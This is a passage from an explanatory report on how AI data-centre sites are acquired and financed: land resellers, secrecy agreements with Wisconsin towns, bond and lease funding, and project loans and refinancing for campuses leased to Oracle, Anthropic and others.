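Resellers argue that they get paid for taking risks and solving problems that others avoid. Claros described landowners who would not pay for power studies without a tenant, and data-centre companies that would not commit to a site without the studies. A reseller breaks this deadlock by paying for the studies itself. It also has to identify promising land. Ali Greenwood of the property broker Cushman & Wakefield received about 100 calls a week from hopeful landowners, and only three or four were worth pursuing.

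Critics regard resellers' profit as mostly scarcity rent, which is income from owning something in short supply rather than from producing more of it. If a substation has 500 megawatts to spare and a reseller reserves them a month before a hyperscaler would have, the reseller can charge a high price for them without adding any capacity. Reselling may also slow development for everyone. Curt Holcomb of JLL told Pascus that entrepreneurs had made half of the large power requests in Texas and had "gummed up the system".

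A high resale price doesn't show that the reseller added anything of value, because a buyer in a hurry will pay as much for a place in the queue as for a new substation. A premium of $200 million is only about 0.5% of the cost of a one-gigawatt data centre. A better test is what would have happened without the reseller. If it found capacity that nobody else had noticed, paid for new equipment or persuaded a sceptical county, the data centre might otherwise have opened later or not at all. But if it only applied for the power first, somebody else would have used that power anyway.

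By this test, the gain in Lamar County looks closer to a scarcity rent. Adams took a risk and did useful work, but planned to sell the land for warehouses. A few million dollars of land and a two-month rezoning do not explain a gain of about $260 million. Cloverleaf has a stronger claim to its profit because it buys electrical equipment and negotiates with utilities, but a reseller that does this work can still collect a scarcity rent on top of a fair return.

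Competition should eventually reduce that rent, and landowners may be getting some of it already. The Port Washington family that sold 173 acres received 17 times the land's fair market value, according to Wisconsin Watch. Their price per acre was more than half the average that Vantage paid Cloverleaf. In Greenleaf, Cloverleaf's highest offer was above that average, even though the site did not yet have power or zoning. That offer may have included a house, but a reseller that has to pay every owner $120,000 an acre has much less room for profit.

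### Hyperscalers try to do without them

A hyperscaler can avoid the reseller's margin by doing the same work itself. Grant Goldman of Ambrose Property Group said hyperscalers find middlemen frustrating and increasingly "wildcat themselves". They have staff to negotiate with utilities and can hire a broker to collect the options.

They also have the credit utilities now ask for. When Goldman's company applied for power at one site, the utility wanted the equivalent of an investment-grade rating before it would do a detailed study. Goldman called this an extreme case, though not an uncommon one. A reseller facing this rule needs a rich partner from the start, and the partner will want much of the profit.

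Holcomb thinks the days of the entrepreneurial wildcatter are "probably over", because almost everyone who owns land now hopes to sell it for a data centre. Dom Espinosa of Newmark agrees that the best chance to collect well-placed sites may have passed. Long waits for power also make the business harder for newcomers. Matt Frey of the construction firm Skanska says utilities are telling applicants to wait until 2030, and more realistically 2033. A three-year option signed today would expire well before then, so a new reseller would have to pay for several extensions or buy the land.

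The same waits make existing power commitments more valuable. Scott Rubinsky, another lawyer at Vinson & Elkins, says resellers who already have land, water and electrical permits remain attractive because buyers want to move quickly. Lambda's decision to use Cloverleaf's Alabama site, about three months after Holcomb's remark appeared, supports this. A hyperscaler can copy a reseller's methods, but one that needs electricity in 2028 may still have to buy a site from someone who applied for power years ago.

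## How the largest technology companies acquire sites

A hyperscaler can buy land from farm owners, from a reseller that has prepared it, or from a public body or utility, or it can lease a campus from another company. Companies often combine these methods. For its campus in Beaver Dam, Wisconsin, Meta acquired 520 acres that had been part of a utility's business park and at least another 226 acres from private landowners, according to Wisconsin Watch.

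### The four routes compared

| Route | Speed | Price | Control | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farms, through agents and shell companies | Slow, because power and zoning are still to come | Usually several times farm value | Buyer chooses the boundaries and the design | The site never gets power or zoning |
| Prepared site from a reseller | Fast, if the power commitment is firm | High, because it includes the reseller's profit | Buyer owns a site that someone else planned | The power agreement is weaker than it looked |
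| Land from a public body or utility | Fast, if the seller has already assembled the land | Varies widely | Buyer owns the site but may have to accept conditions | Residents or new officials turn against the project |
| Leased campus | Often fastest, since the landlord may already be building | Little cash at first, then years of rent | Landlord owns the building, and the lease limits changes | Late delivery, or rent for space the tenant no longer needs |

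A hyperscaler that buys farms itself usually hides its name, as site developers do. A local agent negotiates with the families, and a shell company with no business of its own signs the contracts. Quartz describes places where officials don't learn who the buyer is until the county records the deed. The hyperscaler avoids paying a reseller's margin, but it still has to wait for the utility study and the zoning vote.

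Buying a prepared site, as Amazon did in Lamar County, Georgia, saves much of that time. The buyer still has to check whether the reseller has a signed interconnection agreement or only a place in the utility's queue.

A public seller can offer a large site in one transaction. It usually wants tax revenue and jobs as well as a good price, so it may be willing to sell cheaply to a data centre, or unwilling to sell to one at all. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution reported that Pat Wilson, Georgia's top economic development official, asked data-centre companies, "Please don't take our best industrial sites," because a factory on the same land would employ far more people.

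A technology company that leases a data centre doesn't have to buy land, but its rent has to cover the landlord's land costs, interest and profit. The company also depends on the landlord to finish construction on time.

### What the companies paid per acre

Microsoft's site in Mount Pleasant, Wisconsin, is mostly land that the village had bought for Foxconn, an electronics manufacturer that planned a $9 billion development with 13,000 jobs. Most of that project never happened, and in late 2023 village officials approved Microsoft's purchase of more than 1,000 acres. In August 2024 Microsoft paid $12.75 million for another 70.9 acres nearby, bringing its total to more than 1,270 acres, according to WPR's *Microsoft buys more land in Racine County near data center project*. Wisconsin Watch estimates from county sales records that the company has spent roughly $260 million on land there.

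The table compares these purchases with Microsoft's near Atlanta and with QTS's in Salem Township, Pennsylvania.

| Purchase | Acres | Price | Price per acre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, Beaver Dam, business park land | 520 | At least $10.4 million | At least $20,000 |
| Microsoft, Mount Pleasant, August 2024 parcel | 70.9 | $12.75 million | About $180,000 |
| Microsoft, Mount Pleasant, all land | At least 1,270 | About $260 million | Up to about $205,000 |
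| QTS, Salem Township, March 2026 | About 1,700 | $586 million | About $345,000 |
| Microsoft, south of Atlanta, 2024 | More than 480 | At least $171 million | About $356,000 |

Microsoft paid up to ten times as much per acre in Mount Pleasant as Meta paid in Beaver Dam, although both companies got most of their land from sites that others had assembled for industry. Location explains part of the gap, since Mount Pleasant is 25 miles south of Milwaukee and Beaver Dam is a small city 40 miles from Madison. The sellers' interests probably differed too, because a village that has bought land for a failed project needs to recover its money, while a utility can accept a low price from a buyer that will use its electricity for decades.

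The two companies also plan to spend very different amounts on each acre. Meta's campus will cost about $1 billion and Microsoft's about $20 billion, and land is roughly 1% of the total in both places. Buyers may pay according to the value of what they will build, but the match may also be a coincidence, because Microsoft bought most of the land when its announced plans were a small fraction of $20 billion.

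Stronger competition raised the Atlanta price. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution calls the metropolitan area the world's second-largest data-centre market, and buyers there pay more for sites where they can avoid a rezoning fight. Rural land can cost nearly as much if it has power lines and zoning and its owners negotiate together, as in Salem Township, so distance from a city is a poor predictor of price once a site is ready to build on.

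### Confidentiality agreements with local governments

Hyperscalers also ask local governments to keep their plans secret. Under a typical confidentiality agreement, officials can't reveal the company's name or what it wants to build. The agreement in Beaver Dam went further and prohibited the city's development corporation from disclosing "the existence of the project". Wisconsin Watch's *At least 4 Wisconsin communities signed secrecy deals for billion-dollar data centers* reports how long each project was kept secret.

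| City | Agreement signed | Signed with | Public learned of the project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beaver Dam | December 2023 | Balloonist LLC, a shell company | February 2025 |
| Menomonie | February 2024 | Balloonist LLC | July 2025 |
| Kenosha | May 2024 | Microsoft | About November 2024 |
| Janesville | About September 2025 | Not reported | July 2025, before the agreement |

A company's name can stay secret long after its project becomes public. Beaver Dam announced a "potential data center project" after 14 months of secrecy. A news report identified Meta as the company two months later, but Meta didn't confirm its role until December 2025. Meta had used one shell company, Balloonist, for the confidentiality agreement and another, Degas, for a contract with the city, which made the connection harder to trace.

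Supporters argue that companies need secrecy to keep competitors from learning where they plan to build. Tricia Braun, who leads the Wisconsin Data Center Coalition, says that staff should first check whether a site has suitable zoning, water and electricity, and that the public should hear about the project once it is ready for elected officials to consider. Many proposals fail those checks, so early announcements could alarm residents about data centres that nobody will build. Trent Campbell, who leads Beaver Dam's development corporation, said it was unclear for months whether the project would go ahead.

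Prescott Balch, a retired technology executive who advises residents opposed to data centres, says officials should tell the public as soon as they start considering one, "even if it makes it harder". That would address neighbours' complaint that they hear about projects too late.

Beaver Dam failed to meet even Braun's standard. In July 2024 its council voted 12–0 for a predevelopment agreement with Degas. In November it created a tax increment financing district, which uses the extra property tax from a development to pay for its infrastructure. The agendas and minutes for both meetings omitted any mention of a data centre, and the public announcement came three months after the second vote. The usual argument for secrecy, that landowners would hold out for more money, was also weaker here because about 70% of Meta's known acreage came from one business park.

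Secrecy can also hurt the company. Two months after Menomonie signed its agreement, the city council changed a land-use ordinance so that "warehousing" included data centres. The mayor put the project on hold in September 2025, two months after the public announcement, and the council reversed the change in January 2026. If the plan had been public in 2024, residents might have objected just as strongly, but the developer would have learned of their opposition more than a year earlier.

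In January 2026 Clint Moses, a Republican state representative from Menomonie, introduced a bill to ban nondisclosure agreements for data centres in Wisconsin. Legislators in Florida, Michigan and New Jersey were considering similar bans. A ban alone would not guarantee earlier disclosure. The village of DeForest signed no agreement with QTS, yet its staff discussed strategy with the company for seven months before the public heard about the project. A law requiring officials to describe a project and name the company before the first council vote would address late disclosure more directly, while still leaving time for confidential talks and studies.

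### Paying from cash flow and corporate bonds

A hyperscaler that buys its own site usually pays first from operating cash flow, the money its business generates after running costs. Free cash flow is what remains after capital spending. If it is negative, the company must use savings, borrow or sell shares.

Free cash flow has fallen sharply over the past year. The table gives recent figures for individual companies, taken from Meta's results and Moltzen's *The $50 Billion Week and the Buildout's Debt Challenge* (2026).

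| Company | Period | Free cash flow |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | Third quarter of 2025 | $10.6 billion |
| Meta | Second quarter of 2026 | $0.8 billion |
| Alphabet | Third quarter of 2026 | −$9.1 billion |
| Amazon | Third quarter of 2026 | −$34.9 billion |
| Oracle | Latest reported period | −$5.4 billion |

Meta's quarterly operating cash flow rose from $30.0 billion in the third quarter of 2025 (Meta, 2025) to $31.9 billion in the second quarter of 2026 (Meta, 2026). Its capital spending rose much faster, by about 60%, from $19.4 billion to $31.1 billion, and used up nearly all of that cash.

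The companies have turned to the bond market for the rest. *Big Tech's AI Borrowing Binge Hits Record Levels* (Prior, 2026) reports that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Oracle had issued roughly $194 billion of bonds in 2026 by early August, and that Alphabet was preparing to sell another $25 billion. Between October 29 and November 5, Microsoft, Oracle, Meta and Alphabet borrowed a further $50 billion and €15 billion. *Четыре крупнейших гиперскейлера займут ещё $131 млрд на развитие ИИ-инфраструктуры* (ServerNews, 2026) reports that Amazon arranged an $80 billion credit line at about the same time.

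Meta issued its first bond in August 2022. It now owes bondholders about $109 billion, according to *AI's debt bill* (Rijo, 2026), including $15 billion and €9 billion of bonds sold in November 2026. It will repay the last of them in 2065. Meta has also raised $37.5 billion by selling new shares, and Alphabet has raised $84.75 billion the same way.

These sums are large enough to change the bond market. The Federal Reserve found that debt related to advanced computing made up about 31% of investment-grade bonds issued by non-financial companies in 2026, up from less than 6% in 2023 (Lichtenberg, 2026, *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion*).

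A corporate bond usually costs a hyperscaler less than a project loan for the same building. The company repays its bonds from everything it earns, so one late or empty data centre barely affects the investors. A project lender relies on a single building, which is unfinished when the loan begins. The lender must also pay engineers and lawyers to check the site, the power agreement and the lease, and may find the loan hard to sell. The bonds behind Meta's Louisiana campus paid about 2.25 percentage points more than US Treasuries, even though S&P rated them A+, according to invest24. If project debt costs one percentage point more than a corporate bond, a company that borrows $13 billion for a one-gigawatt campus pays an extra $130 million a year.

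Borrowing directly is less of an advantage for a company with weaker credit. On notes due in 2046, Microsoft pays 6.15%, Meta 7.35% and Oracle 8.65%. Oracle would pay $325 million a year more than Microsoft to borrow $13 billion. It therefore has a stronger reason to let a landlord borrow instead, though the landlord's lenders will also consider Oracle's credit because they depend on its rent.

Corporate bonds also make it easier for a company to buy land quickly. It can spend the money on any site, so it doesn't need a lender to approve the title, the zoning or the power agreement before it buys a farm. If the project fails, the company still owes the full amount.

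### Owning or leasing

Whether owning or leasing is cheaper depends heavily on what the building will be worth when the lease ends. Figures from Amazon's November 2026 deal with the investment firm Blackstone allow a rough calculation. Amazon agreed to sell control of two new campuses in northern Indiana and Mississippi to a Blackstone property trust and rent them back. secwatch.observer's *BXDC Q3 net income $15.6M; agrees $5.0B Amazon sale-leaseback* (2026) gives a total value of $5.0 billion for 13 buildings with 647 megawatts of power.

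The first year's rent is 7.0% of the price, or about $350 million. It rises 2.75% a year over a 12-year lease, and Amazon can renew for up to 20 more years. The first year's rent works out to about $45 per kilowatt a month, compared with roughly $117 in the first year of CleanSpark's lease in Georgia. The buildings Amazon is leasing are "powered shells", meaning that the landlord provides the structure and an electricity supply, and the tenant installs most of the other equipment.

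Suppose Amazon receives the full $5.0 billion, pays rent at the end of each year and leaves after 12 years. The deal then resembles a loan that Amazon repays with 12 years of rent and the buildings themselves. If the buildings are worth *V* at the end, in billions of dollars, the yearly cost of this financing is the rate *r* that satisfies

*5.0 = Σ [0.35 × 1.0275^(t − 1) ÷ (1 + r)^t] + V ÷ (1 + r)^12*

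where *t* runs from 1 to 12.

| Value of the buildings after 12 years | Yearly cost of the financing |
|---|---|
| $5.0 billion | 8.0% |
| $3.3 billion | 6.0% |
| $2.5 billion | 4.9% |

If Amazon can borrow at 6%, selling the buildings and renting them back is cheaper than keeping them and issuing a bond only if the buildings lose more than a third of their value. Blackstone's investors would bear that loss. Amazon probably knows more than any investor about how long it will want these buildings, so a buyer should ask why it is willing to sell.

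Technology companies consider more than cost when deciding whether to own or lease a data centre. Owning lets a company rebuild a hall for new chips without a landlord's permission and stay as long as it likes. Leasing gives it access to sites where other developers secured power years ago. A short lease also lets it leave if demand falls, but landlords of new campuses usually want a commitment of 15 years or more.

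Accounting rules give companies another reason to lease. Capital spending includes finance leases, which resemble purchases, but not operating leases, which resemble ordinary rent. Under a common test, a lease counts as a finance lease if it covers at least 75% of the building's remaining useful life. A 15-year lease meets that test if the building is expected to last 15 years, but not if it is expected to last 25. Microsoft recently extended the estimated life of its data centres from 15 years to 25. Its finance chief, Amy Hood, said more of its future leases would therefore count as operating leases, and adjusted the forecast for 2026 capital spending to about $175 billion, according to PYMNTS's *Microsoft Extends Data Center Lifespans to Soften AI Buildout Costs*. Microsoft's other spending plans for the year did not change.

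### Leases that have not yet begun

A company reports a lease that it has signed but that has not started in a footnote to its accounts, not as a debt on its balance sheet. The lease starts when the landlord hands over the building, which can be years after the signing. *Leases Not Yet Commenced* (Sean, 2026) adds up these leases in the latest filings of Microsoft, Meta, Alphabet, Amazon and Oracle. The total is about $1,304 billion, nearly double what it was in February.

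| Published | Leases signed but not begun, same five companies | Source |
|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | $662 billion | Fortune (2026) |
| August 2026 | About $1,090 billion | 中财网's *AI数据中心热潮下巨头背负1万亿租赁重压* (2026) |
| November 2026 | About $1,304 billion | Sean |

Other published totals count different things. Moody's Ratings (2026) reported $969 billion in February because it included leases that had already begun. The Federal Reserve's figure of more than $1 trillion covers seven companies, including the chip makers Nvidia and Broadcom, and runs only to mid-2026.

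Microsoft had the largest lease commitments, with $329.1 billion at the end of June, up from $92.7 billion a year earlier. Meta's total grew 27.5% in the latest quarter and Alphabet's grew 53.2%. Some of these payments may never fall due. According to btw.media, some of Microsoft's leases still depend on contract conditions being met, and a landlord that never delivers a building cannot collect rent for it.

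The totals also add up future payments without discounting them to present value, so they look larger than a debt of the same value. If the five companies paid the $1,304 billion in equal yearly amounts over 15 years, starting three years from now, those payments would be worth about $750 billion today at an interest rate of 6%. The rent would be $87 billion a year, more than the $62 billion that the four largest spenders had left after capital spending in the past year.

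Oracle has taken on the most risk for its size. By August it had signed $260 billion of leases that had not yet begun, nearly seven times the lease debts already on its balance sheet, according to 中财网. Most hyperscalers could use spare space for their other businesses, but Oracle has fewer businesses that could fill it. Its leases run for 15 to 19 years, and it has warned investors that its customers' contracts may not last as long.

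## Project finance: borrowing against the lease

When a hyperscaler signs a 15- or 20-year lease for an unbuilt data centre, banks will usually lend most of the construction cost, because they expect the rent to repay them. A project company with no other business can therefore borrow billions of dollars, even though its owners have promised the banks little beyond their investment in the project.

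### From equity to rent

The project company acquires the site and, before construction, signs a build-to-suit lease, a long lease on a building made to the tenant's design. Its owners put in equity, their own money, which they lose first if the project fails. Lenders commit the rest but pay it out monthly. The builder submits its bills, an engineer working for the lenders checks the progress, and the project company draws enough of the loan to pay. Lenders usually want the owners to spend their equity before the loan, or at least in step with it.

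Suppose a project company is building a 175-megawatt data centre for $1.9 billion, or about $11 million a megawatt. The owners put in $400 million and the lenders $1.5 billion. An unfinished building earns no rent, so the budget has to include interest on the loan during construction. If the company draws the $1.5 billion evenly over two years at 7%, the interest comes to roughly $105 million before the tenant moves in. Each month of delay after that adds almost $9 million in interest.

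Once the data centre opens, the tenant pays its rent into an account that the lenders control. Under a typical loan agreement, the rent goes first to taxes, insurance and running costs, then to interest and principal, and then to a reserve that could cover several months of loan payments. The owners get whatever is left. If income falls too close to the amount due on the loan, the agreement usually stops payments to the owners, even if the lenders are still being paid in full and on time.

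Lenders normally take a mortgage on the land and building, a claim on the rent and a pledge of the owners' shares in the project company. The pledge lets them take over the whole company, with its lease, permits and power agreement, instead of selling an empty building. Foley adds that the rights to run power lines and water pipes across neighbouring land must survive a foreclosure. Without those rights, a lender that seized the data centre might be unable to supply it with electricity.

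### Why lenders study the lease

A data centre on former farmland has few other uses, so its value depends mostly on its tenant. Lenders want to know whether the tenant can pay rent for 15 or 20 years, and whether any clause in the lease would let it stop paying. They prefer a lease that requires the tenant to pay full rent even if it loses its customers or stops using the building.

Foley warns about exit rights, rent cuts for late power, and co-tenancy clauses, which typically let a tenant pay less or leave if another tenant leaves. A tenant has good reason to refuse to pay for a hall without electricity, but if the utility delivers power late, the lender shares the cost of a delay that neither it nor the developer could prevent.

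Some developers also run equipment for the tenant. Foley notes that the tenant will then want a company with substantial funds to guarantee the service, because the project company has none. The project company is meant to protect the developer's other assets, but a developer that gives this guarantee puts some of them at risk.

Lenders can't always tell from a tenant's credit rating where the rent will come from. An $18 billion loan is paying for a campus that Oracle has leased in Doña Ana County, New Mexico. According to 钛媒体's *甲骨文180亿美元数据中心债务因地方反对而承压*, the campus is central to a $300 billion contract under which Oracle supplies computing to OpenAI. If OpenAI stops paying, Oracle should still owe the rent but would find it much harder to pay. 高, in *甲骨文180亿AI贷款折价滞销，AI融资链压力浮现*, cites an OpenAI presentation that forecasts revenue rising from $36 billion in 2026 to $350 billion in 2030. OpenAI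 still expects to spend $278 billion more than it takes in over those years. The New Mexico lenders therefore depend indirectly on OpenAI's ability to raise that money.

### How lenders size the loan

Lenders decide how much income they need by setting a debt service coverage ratio, the project's yearly net income divided by the interest and principal due that year. They then calculate the largest loan that the income can repay:

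*Loan = (yearly net income ÷ coverage ratio) × annuity factor*

The annuity factor is what a lender will advance today for each dollar a year it expects to receive. At an interest rate *r* over *n* years, it is

*Annuity factor = (1 − (1 + r)^−n) ÷ r*

Suppose the 175-megawatt data centre earns $300 million a year after running costs, slightly less than the average rent CleanSpark expects for the same capacity in Georgia. With a coverage ratio of 1.3, $231 million of that can go to lenders each year, and the owners keep the other $69 million. At 7% interest over 20 years the annuity factor is 10.59, so the owners can borrow about $2.4 billion, or $14 million a megawatt.

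A lender that trusts the tenant less charges more interest and asks for a higher ratio and faster repayment. The rates in this table are illustrative, but their range matches the gap between Microsoft's and Oracle's borrowing costs.

| Case | Interest rate | Coverage ratio | Years | Loan | Loan per megawatt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong tenant | 6.5% | 1.2 | 20 | $2.75 billion | $15.7 million |
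| Base case | 7% | 1.3 | 20 | $2.44 billion | $14.0 million |
| Base case with higher interest rates | 8% | 1.3 | 20 | $2.27 billion | $12.9 million |
| Weak tenant | 9% | 1.5 | 15 | $1.61 billion | $9.2 million |

The landlord can borrow about 40% less against the weak tenant's lease than against the strong tenant's, even though both tenants have promised the same rent. For a given tenant, a rise of one percentage point in interest rates reduces the amount the landlord can borrow by about $180 million.

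All four loans are larger than the $1.5 billion in the example, and three exceed the full cost of the building. Construction lenders rarely lend that much, because owners with none of their own money at stake have less reason to finish a troubled project. Lenders therefore also limit the loan-to-cost ratio, the share of the project's cost that is borrowed. At a limit of about 80%, the project company can borrow at most $1.5 billion during construction, however good its lease.

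Actual construction loans also come to less than $14 million a megawatt. Vantage Data Centers (2025) borrowed $2.25 billion, or $11.7 million a megawatt, for three leased buildings in New Albany, Ohio, totalling 192 megawatts. An early loan for a campus in Abilene, Texas, came to $11.2 million a megawatt.

The simple formula also assumes level income, but rent usually rises each year. On CleanSpark's terms, the example's first-year rent would be about $246 million, only 1.07 times the $231 million due to lenders. A cautious lender could size the loan on that first year's rent, which would reduce the loan to $2.0 billion. Or it could let the payments rise with the rent, keeping the ratio at 1.3 throughout. With rent rising 3% a year, this would support a loan of $2.5 billion, but the lender would wait longer for much of its money.

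A ratio of 1.3 means that income can fall by 23% before the project company misses a payment. A single lease clause can eliminate that margin if it lets the tenant reduce its rent in proportion to any shortfall in power. If the utility then delivers only three-quarters of the promised power, income falls to $225 million, which is less than the $231 million due. A lender will therefore want the lease to be consistent with the power agreement, especially if the utility can interrupt the supply.

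### Borrowing before there is a building

Small site developers can rarely borrow, but a large data-centre developer sometimes can, even before it has rent to pledge.

In September 2026 Vantage arranged a $2 billion revolving credit facility for early-stage work in North America. It runs for five years, with options to extend. Vantage borrows from the facility to develop a site, repays it when that site gets its own financing, and can then borrow the same money again for another site (Global Data Center Hub, 2026, *Vantage's $2 Billion Is Not Backed by Data Centers. Not Yet*). The collateral is three projects still in development, and Vantage can add more.

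A dozen insurers and other institutions provided the money. Global Data Center Hub considers this a significant change, because insurers have usually lent against buildings that already earn rent. They are lending earlier here, but it is hard to tell how much risk they have accepted. Vantage did not identify the three projects, and a site with a signed lease and power agreement is much safer collateral than farmland awaiting a zoning vote. It also did not disclose the interest rate, the share of the projects' value it can borrow, or whether the lenders have a claim on the rest of the company.

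Repayment of a revolving loan also depends on the next lender. If construction loans become hard to get, finished sites must stay in the pool with unfinished ones, and the insurers may have to wait for their money.

Vantage has raised early money from other kinds of lender too. Banks had already provided a $5.75 billion corporate facility that can pay for land. Proskauer (2026), a law firm, advised funds run by the investment manager Ares on a $2.4 billion facility that repays older debt and supports development and construction. Ares committed about $1.6 billion but paid out only $330 million at closing, so the announced size of a facility can be several times what the developer has borrowed. Another developer, Aligned, borrowed against six projects nearer completion. Pulse 2.0's *Aligned Data Centers* describes a $2.58 billion revolving facility from insurers and pension funds, with a three-year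 term and two one-year extensions.

### Construction loans and refinancing

Construction loans cover most of the cost of building. They normally last only a few years and have a floating interest rate. During construction, the lender depends on the builder, the utility and the equipment suppliers as well as the tenant, but a strong lease can outweigh the risk of relying on them. Two agencies gave Vantage's Ohio loan private investment-grade ratings, and Vantage said it was one of the first data-centre construction loans to receive such ratings.

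Developers can also add to a construction loan as a campus grows. DataBank borrowed $2 billion in April for the first three of eight buildings planned on its 292-acre site in Red Oak, Texas, and increased the loan by $650 million in June (The Real Deal, *DataBank lands more than $1B boost for Red Oak data center megacampus*, 2026). Lending in phases limits what the banks can lose if tenants stop signing leases.

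After the tenant moves in, the construction risk is gone and the owner can replace the loan with cheaper, longer debt. The new lender bases the loan on the rent rather than the cost of the building. In the example, a new loan of $2.4 billion would repay the $1.5 billion construction loan and leave $0.9 billion. The owners would recover their $0.4 billion of equity and take out another $0.5 billion, while still owning the building. This refinancing is the main reason developers can build one campus after another without raising all the equity again.

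Refinancing may also raise too little to repay the original loan. Suppose the original lenders had lent 88% of the cost, or $1.7 billion, and the tenant's credit had weakened by the time the loan was due. On the table's terms for a weak tenant, the owners could borrow only $1.6 billion. They would have to put in more of their own money, ask for an extension or sell.

The new debt takes several forms, the simplest of which is a loan from a new lender that replaces the existing lender's. Private lenders can provide very large sums this way. *Blue Owl Capital Provides $975M for Northern Virginia Data Center* (Pascus, 2026) describes one such loan, for a fully leased campus in suburban Gainesville, Virginia.

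The project company can also sell bonds backed by its single campus, like those behind Meta's campus in rural Louisiana. A group of banks led by Morgan Stanley plans to refinance $15 billion of debt in the bond market for a campus of roughly 2,000 acres in Hubbard, Texas. Colliander (2026) reports in *Bankernas AI-larm* that the developer, Nexus Data Centers, has leased the campus to Anthropic with backing from Google. The banks intend to refinance as soon as Nexus has drawn the loans, while the campus is still under construction. Bond investors would then take over some of the construction risk that banks normally carry until the building opens.

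Asset-backed securities usually combine the rent from several data centres. A separate company collects the rent and sells notes, which it repays in a fixed order. If it sells $800 million of senior notes and $200 million of junior notes, holders of the junior notes absorb the first $200 million of losses. They therefore receive a higher interest rate, and the senior notes get a better credit rating. Vantage sold $255 million of notes in September 2025 with ratings of A− and BBB−, according to Miller Thomson's *Vantage Data Centers (“Vantage”) completes USD $255 million structured debt financing*. Refinancing the $13 billion of buildings on the hypothetical one-gigawatt campus would take about 50 sales of that size.

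Commercial mortgage-backed securities work similarly, but a mortgage on one or more finished properties backs the bonds. A trust holds the mortgage and passes the borrower's payments to the bondholders. Investors can compare the data centre with the offices and warehouses they already lend against, though few of those depend so heavily on one tenant.

The bond market will have to provide most of the debt. JPMorgan expects investment-grade markets to supply more than $2.1 trillion for data centres over the next five years, and riskier bonds and loans to supply about $350 billion more. Buyers of those bonds will need evidence that tenants will keep paying rent in a bad year, so the leases developers sign now will largely determine who can refinance.

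### Borrowing against chips

A neocloud such as Lambda needs a different kind of loan because it spends most of its money on chips. On October 1, 2026, Lambda borrowed $1.0 billion at a fixed 6.78% to buy servers. As with a building loan, the lenders relied mainly on customer contracts, here with two investment-grade companies. Moody's rated the loan Baa1, which is also investment grade.

According to *How Contracts Turn GPUs Into Investment-Grade Debt* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026), lenders are protected mainly because Lambda can draw each part of the loan only when a group of servers starts working for a customer. Lambda therefore bears the risk of late delivery or faulty installation. A lender to a building has no such protection, because the builder needs to be paid before there is anything to rent.

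Chips lose value much faster than buildings, so loans for them have to be repaid sooner. An earlier Lambda loan, for $926 million, closed in August 2026 and must be fully repaid by the end of 2030. Repaying $1 billion at 6.78% takes about $294 million a year over four years, compared with $93 million a year over 20. Chips therefore have to earn far more each year than buildings do for every dollar borrowed.

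Some lenders have accepted more risk than that. *The Contracts Run Three Years. CoreWeave's Newest Debt Runs Five* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) describes a five-year, $2.6 billion loan that CoreWeave arranged in August 2026. If CoreWeave repaid it in equal yearly amounts at 7% interest, it would still owe about $1.1 billion when the average customer contract ended after three years, and would then need new customers for three-year-old chips.

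Ratings vary widely even for the same borrower. Moody's gave CoreWeave's $8.5 billion chip loan of March 2026 an A3 rating, which the law firm Latham & Watkins (2026) describes as the first investment-grade rating for this kind of debt. CoreWeave's $3.1 billion loan two months later received Ba2, which is below investment grade. For both buildings and chips, a rating applies to a particular loan and its contracts, so investors can't assume that the borrower's next loan will be as safe.

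### The largest rural loans

The Abilene campus shows how quickly the sums grew. JPMorgan Chase lent $2.3 billion in January 2025 for the first 206 megawatts (Coen, 2025, *JP Morgan Chase Supplies $2.3B for Texas Data Center Project*). The investment firm Blue Owl, the developer Crusoe and a third partner had formed a $3.4 billion joint venture for the project. If $3.4 billion was the full cost, the loan covered 68% of it. Later in 2025, FStech's *JPMorgan and MUFG to lead $22bn financing for Vantage Data Centers* described a $15 billion Texas project for Oracle and OpenAI that Blue Owl had helped to finance. This was almost certainly the same campus after its expansion.

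FStech reported that JPMorgan and the Japanese bank MUFG had agreed to arrange $22 billion of debt for Frontier, a $25 billion Vantage campus on 1,200 acres in Shackelford County, Texas. Two of Vantage's investors, Silver Lake and DigitalBridge, were expected to provide the other $3 billion. Vantage planned to open the first of ten buildings in mid-2026 and the last by the end of 2028.

Banks later financed Frontier together with Vantage's site in Port Washington, Wisconsin, in a $38 billion package. About 20 banks made the New Mexico loan in November 2025, according to Bloomberg's *Banks Lend $18 Billion for Oracle-Tied Data Center in New Mexico* (2025). Blue Owl also invested several billion dollars of equity in the New Mexico project.

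| Site | Date | Debt | Equity | Tenant | Lead banks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abilene, Texas, first phase | January 2025 | $2.3 billion | About $1.1 billion, if the cost was $3.4 billion | Oracle | JPMorgan |
| Frontier, Texas, as first reported | 2025 | $22 billion | $3 billion | Oracle | JPMorgan, MUFG |
| Frontier and Port Washington, Wisconsin | By April 2026 | $38 billion | Not reported | Oracle | JPMorgan, MUFG and others |
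| Doña Ana County, New Mexico | November 2025 | $18 billion | Several billion dollars | Oracle | SMBC, BNP Paribas, Goldman Sachs, MUFG |
| Hubbard, Texas | August 2026 | $15 billion | Not reported | Anthropic | Morgan Stanley and others |

The $38 billion presumably includes the debt first reported for Frontier, so adding the two figures would probably count that debt twice. SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia could reportedly backstop $250B loan for new OpenAI data center campus* (2026) describes a loan under discussion that would be more than ten times the size of the first Frontier loan.

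Frontier's debt, at 88% of the project's cost, is high for a campus that had yet to open, but borrowing that much could raise its owners' return. Suppose the finished campus earns 10% of its cost, or $2.5 billion a year. Repaying $22 billion over 20 years at 7% would take $2.1 billion a year, for a coverage ratio of 1.2. The owners would receive the remaining $0.4 billion, a yearly return of 14% on their $3 billion of equity. If they borrowed 68%, as in Abilene, they would need $8 billion of equity and would earn about 11% on it.

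More debt also leaves the lenders with less protection. A 12% fall in the campus's value would wipe out Frontier's equity, while Abilene's could absorb a fall of 32%. Lenders can justify Frontier's higher debt if they are confident that Oracle will pay, because they would then never need to sell the building. But four of the five loans in the table depend on Oracle paying, so a bank that lent in Texas, Wisconsin and New Mexico would still be relying on a single tenant.

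### Selling the loan on

No bank wants to hold an $18 billion loan to one project company. A few banks therefore underwrite the loan, meaning they commit to provide the full amount, and then sell most of it to others in a process called syndication. The developer knows the money will be there, and the banks earn a fee for carrying the risk until they complete the sales. They usually sell first to other banks and then to a wider group of investors, such as insurers and loan funds.

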